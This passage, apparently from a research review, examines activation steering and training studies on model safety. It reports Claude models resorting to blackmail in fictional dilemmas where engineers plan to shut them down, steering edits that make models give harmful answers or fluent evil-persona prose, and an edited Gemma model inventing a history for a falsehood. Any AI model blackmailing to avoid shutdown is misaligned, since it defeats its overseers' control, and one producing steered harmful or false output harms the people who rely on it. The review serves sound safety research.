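For comparison, Cao and colleagues built a vector in the same way from fine-tuning on secure code. At the same strength, the steered model gave no harmful answers, and 612 of its 613 answers were coherent. This suggests that the vector's content matters, but the researchers did not make the two vectors the same length, so the secure-code vector may have moved activations less. The model fine-tuned on secure code gave coherent harmful answers to 10% of the requests in one benchmark and 15% in the other, so even training on harmless data weakened its safety.

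Both benchmarks consist of open requests for harmful material, so they mainly measure whether the model stops refusing. Research on emergent misalignment has focused more on bad answers to innocent, open-ended questions. Cao and colleagues also relied on the judge to assess coherence and didn't check whether the steered activations were natural. They steered the model only while it processed the request and began its answer, which may help explain why the rest of the text could stay coherent even if the first activations were unusual.

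### A fluent falsehood and a fluent villain

In an anecdote from a forum post, the writer edited a Gemma model with one billion parameters so that it would treat the Moon as made of cheese. The edit replaced each activation h with Wh + b, with W and b fitted by regression on pairs of contrasting prompts. When the regression fitted those pairs closely, the model stuttered between "rock" and "cheese". With much stronger regularisation, which penalises large entries in W, the model said that the Moon was made of cheese and invented a history of the theory that began with Greek astronomers.

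The writer suggested that the second edit had found a path through activation space along which the falsehood seemed logical. Nobody measured that path, and the post gives only one extended example, in which the model still repeats words such as "layered". Stronger regularization also changes the size of the edit, so the model may have stopped stuttering just because the edit was smaller.

Luo and colleagues provide better evidence, because their diffusion correction deliberately moves steered activations towards natural ones, and it made an evil persona more fluent at the same strength. They also compared examples with the same fluency score, 34 out of 100. When asked about digital privacy, the uncorrected model rambled about possessing supreme knowledge, while the corrected model called itself "a humble observer" who listened to people's screams of despair as they gave up what they held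 dear.

The edit was intended to produce an evil persona, and the experiment shows that pulling activations towards those typical of web text can leave that persona in place and improve its prose. It does not show that this correction makes an otherwise decent model worse. Luo and colleagues consider the safety risks of their method minimal because it generates activations rather than text, but the correction would help anyone who wanted a harmful model to write more fluently.

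### Training close to the test

Training studies often use "in distribution" differently, to describe data that resembles the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic responded when its Claude models behaved badly in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model learns that engineers plan to shut it down and has the chance to blackmail one of them.

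The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated examples in which the model faced similar dilemmas and declined to misbehave. Its average rate of misconduct on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then had the model write new answers under instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and trained it on those answers without the instructions. This cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger dataset of the same kind cut it to about 1%.

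These gains did not carry over to a separate automated audit of a wider range of behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the dilemmas.

A less similar dataset worked better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself has no opportunity to misbehave. Three million tokens of it improved behaviour as much as about 85 million tokens of the original kind, and the resulting model also did best on the audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of misconduct on the tests was 19%.

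Kutasov and colleagues did not measure how far training moved the model's predictions or activations, so the failure of training on data similar to the test is not evidence against keeping a model close to the original. One of their comparisons does bear on the earlier advice to train on a model's own answers. The first two datasets both contained Claude's own answers, and in both the model acted correctly. The answers written under extra instructions were probably less typical of the unprompted model, yet they improved its conduct much more. Ordinary samples may be better for preserving old skills but worse for teaching a model to act differently.

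### Bad content in the training distribution

Cases like the evil persona are to be expected, because training text contains lies, errors and villains, and a model that has learned to predict this text can produce all of them. Checking that output resembles the training text can rule out gibberish, but not dishonest passages that are as typical of that text as honest ones.

We can think of a model's output as a mixture of characters c:

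P(text) = Σ P(c) P(text | c)

An edit could make a model more likely to answer as a villain without changing how the villain writes. Suppose the original model would answer as a villain 1% of the time and the edited model always does. The KL divergence of the edited model from the original is then at most log(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats for the whole answer. Ziegler and colleagues allowed about twice that divergence when training their models to write cheerful prose. Over a 200-token answer, 4.6 nats averages 0.023 nats per token. Once the first few words have established that a villain is speaking, each later word is about as probable as under the original model.

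Kutasov and colleagues suspect something similar happens in the blackmail test. They think Claude's safety training, which at the time consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, did not cover such situations. The model may then have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI character in science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

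OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives reason to doubt how much such stories matter. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well, and another copy on the same number about AIs that chose badly. They then put both copies, and a third trained on neither set, through reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On most tests of conversation, the two trained on the documents scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as the third. On tests in which the models acted as agents, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly.

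Blackmail was one of the exceptions, since the copy trained on text about good choices did better on that test, but the copy trained on text about bad choices did better on another. The OpenAI experiment also left out safety training, whereas Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through training aimed at preventing harm. Later training may determine how much the documents matter. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values if they are first trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

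The dispute is about whether reading about bad conduct makes a model behave badly. The argument from bad content depends only on the weaker premise that bad conduct is among the things a model has learned to write, and the OpenAI results do not contradict that premise.

### The range of the well-behaved assistant

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that web text is the wrong reference set. If "in distribution" means close to the states of a well-behaved assistant, an evil persona is out of distribution even if its prose is natural. Activation capping uses a version of this idea, and it made harmful replies rarer.

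The success of capping is not a clean test of the reply, though. Lu and colleagues set the minimum at the 25th percentile of 912,000 responses, some from the default assistant and some from models playing other characters. That percentile is close to the average for the assistant's own responses rather than the edge of their range, so capping pushes many ordinary responses towards a more typical assistant. That push could explain the benefit, whether or not the result stays in the assistant's range.

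In the plot by Goyal and Daumé III, harmful requests with a jailbreak lay near the harmless requests that a good assistant answers. A test that compares activations with the assistant's usual ones could therefore fail to flag a model that is about to help with something harmful. The plot shows only two directions, so other directions might still separate the two kinds of request.

The right behaviour also depends on the request. An assistant should explain how to make a prop knife but refuse to explain how to make a bomb. A model that swapped these responses would behave badly, even though assistants often explain things and often refuse. A useful reference set must therefore pair requests with suitable responses, so someone has to judge which responses are suitable before anyone measures distance from the set.

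A model that keeps its assistant identity can still behave badly. In the test by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude misbehaved less under its own name, but they say its rate of misconduct was still quite high.

The reply fares better when it concerns outputs and specific kinds of request. Li and Kasneci tried to repair steering vectors by removing a single learned direction r:

v* = v − (r·v)r

They chose r to meet three goals. The steered model should be at least as likely as the unsteered one to use words of refusal on harmful requests. Its predictions on prompts about the trait should stay close to those it made with the original vector. It should not refuse harmless requests more often than before. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over three traits and seven test conditions, and the share of the intended effect that survived.

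| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed | Effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 | 105% |
| Qwen, 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 | 88% |
| Llama, 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 | 113% |

Removing the standard refusal direction helped much less, even though overlap with it had predicted the harm well. Refusal may depend on several directions, or later layers may rebuild the removed part. The learned direction also protected the models against three kinds of attack not used in its training.

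This is close to a comparison at equal effect, and it suggests that much of the harm was avoidable. It doesn't show that activations became more natural, because Li and Kasneci didn't measure their distance from natural ones. In its general form, their method also restores the vector's original length, so the repaired edit moves activations as far as the original edit did.

The repair depends on listing in advance what to protect. When Li and Kasneci dropped the second and third goals in a test on the Llama model, it gave slightly fewer harmful answers than without steering, but its refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points. The unsteered model is also an imperfect standard for refusals, since the smaller Qwen model gave harmful answers in about a quarter of the tests before steering.
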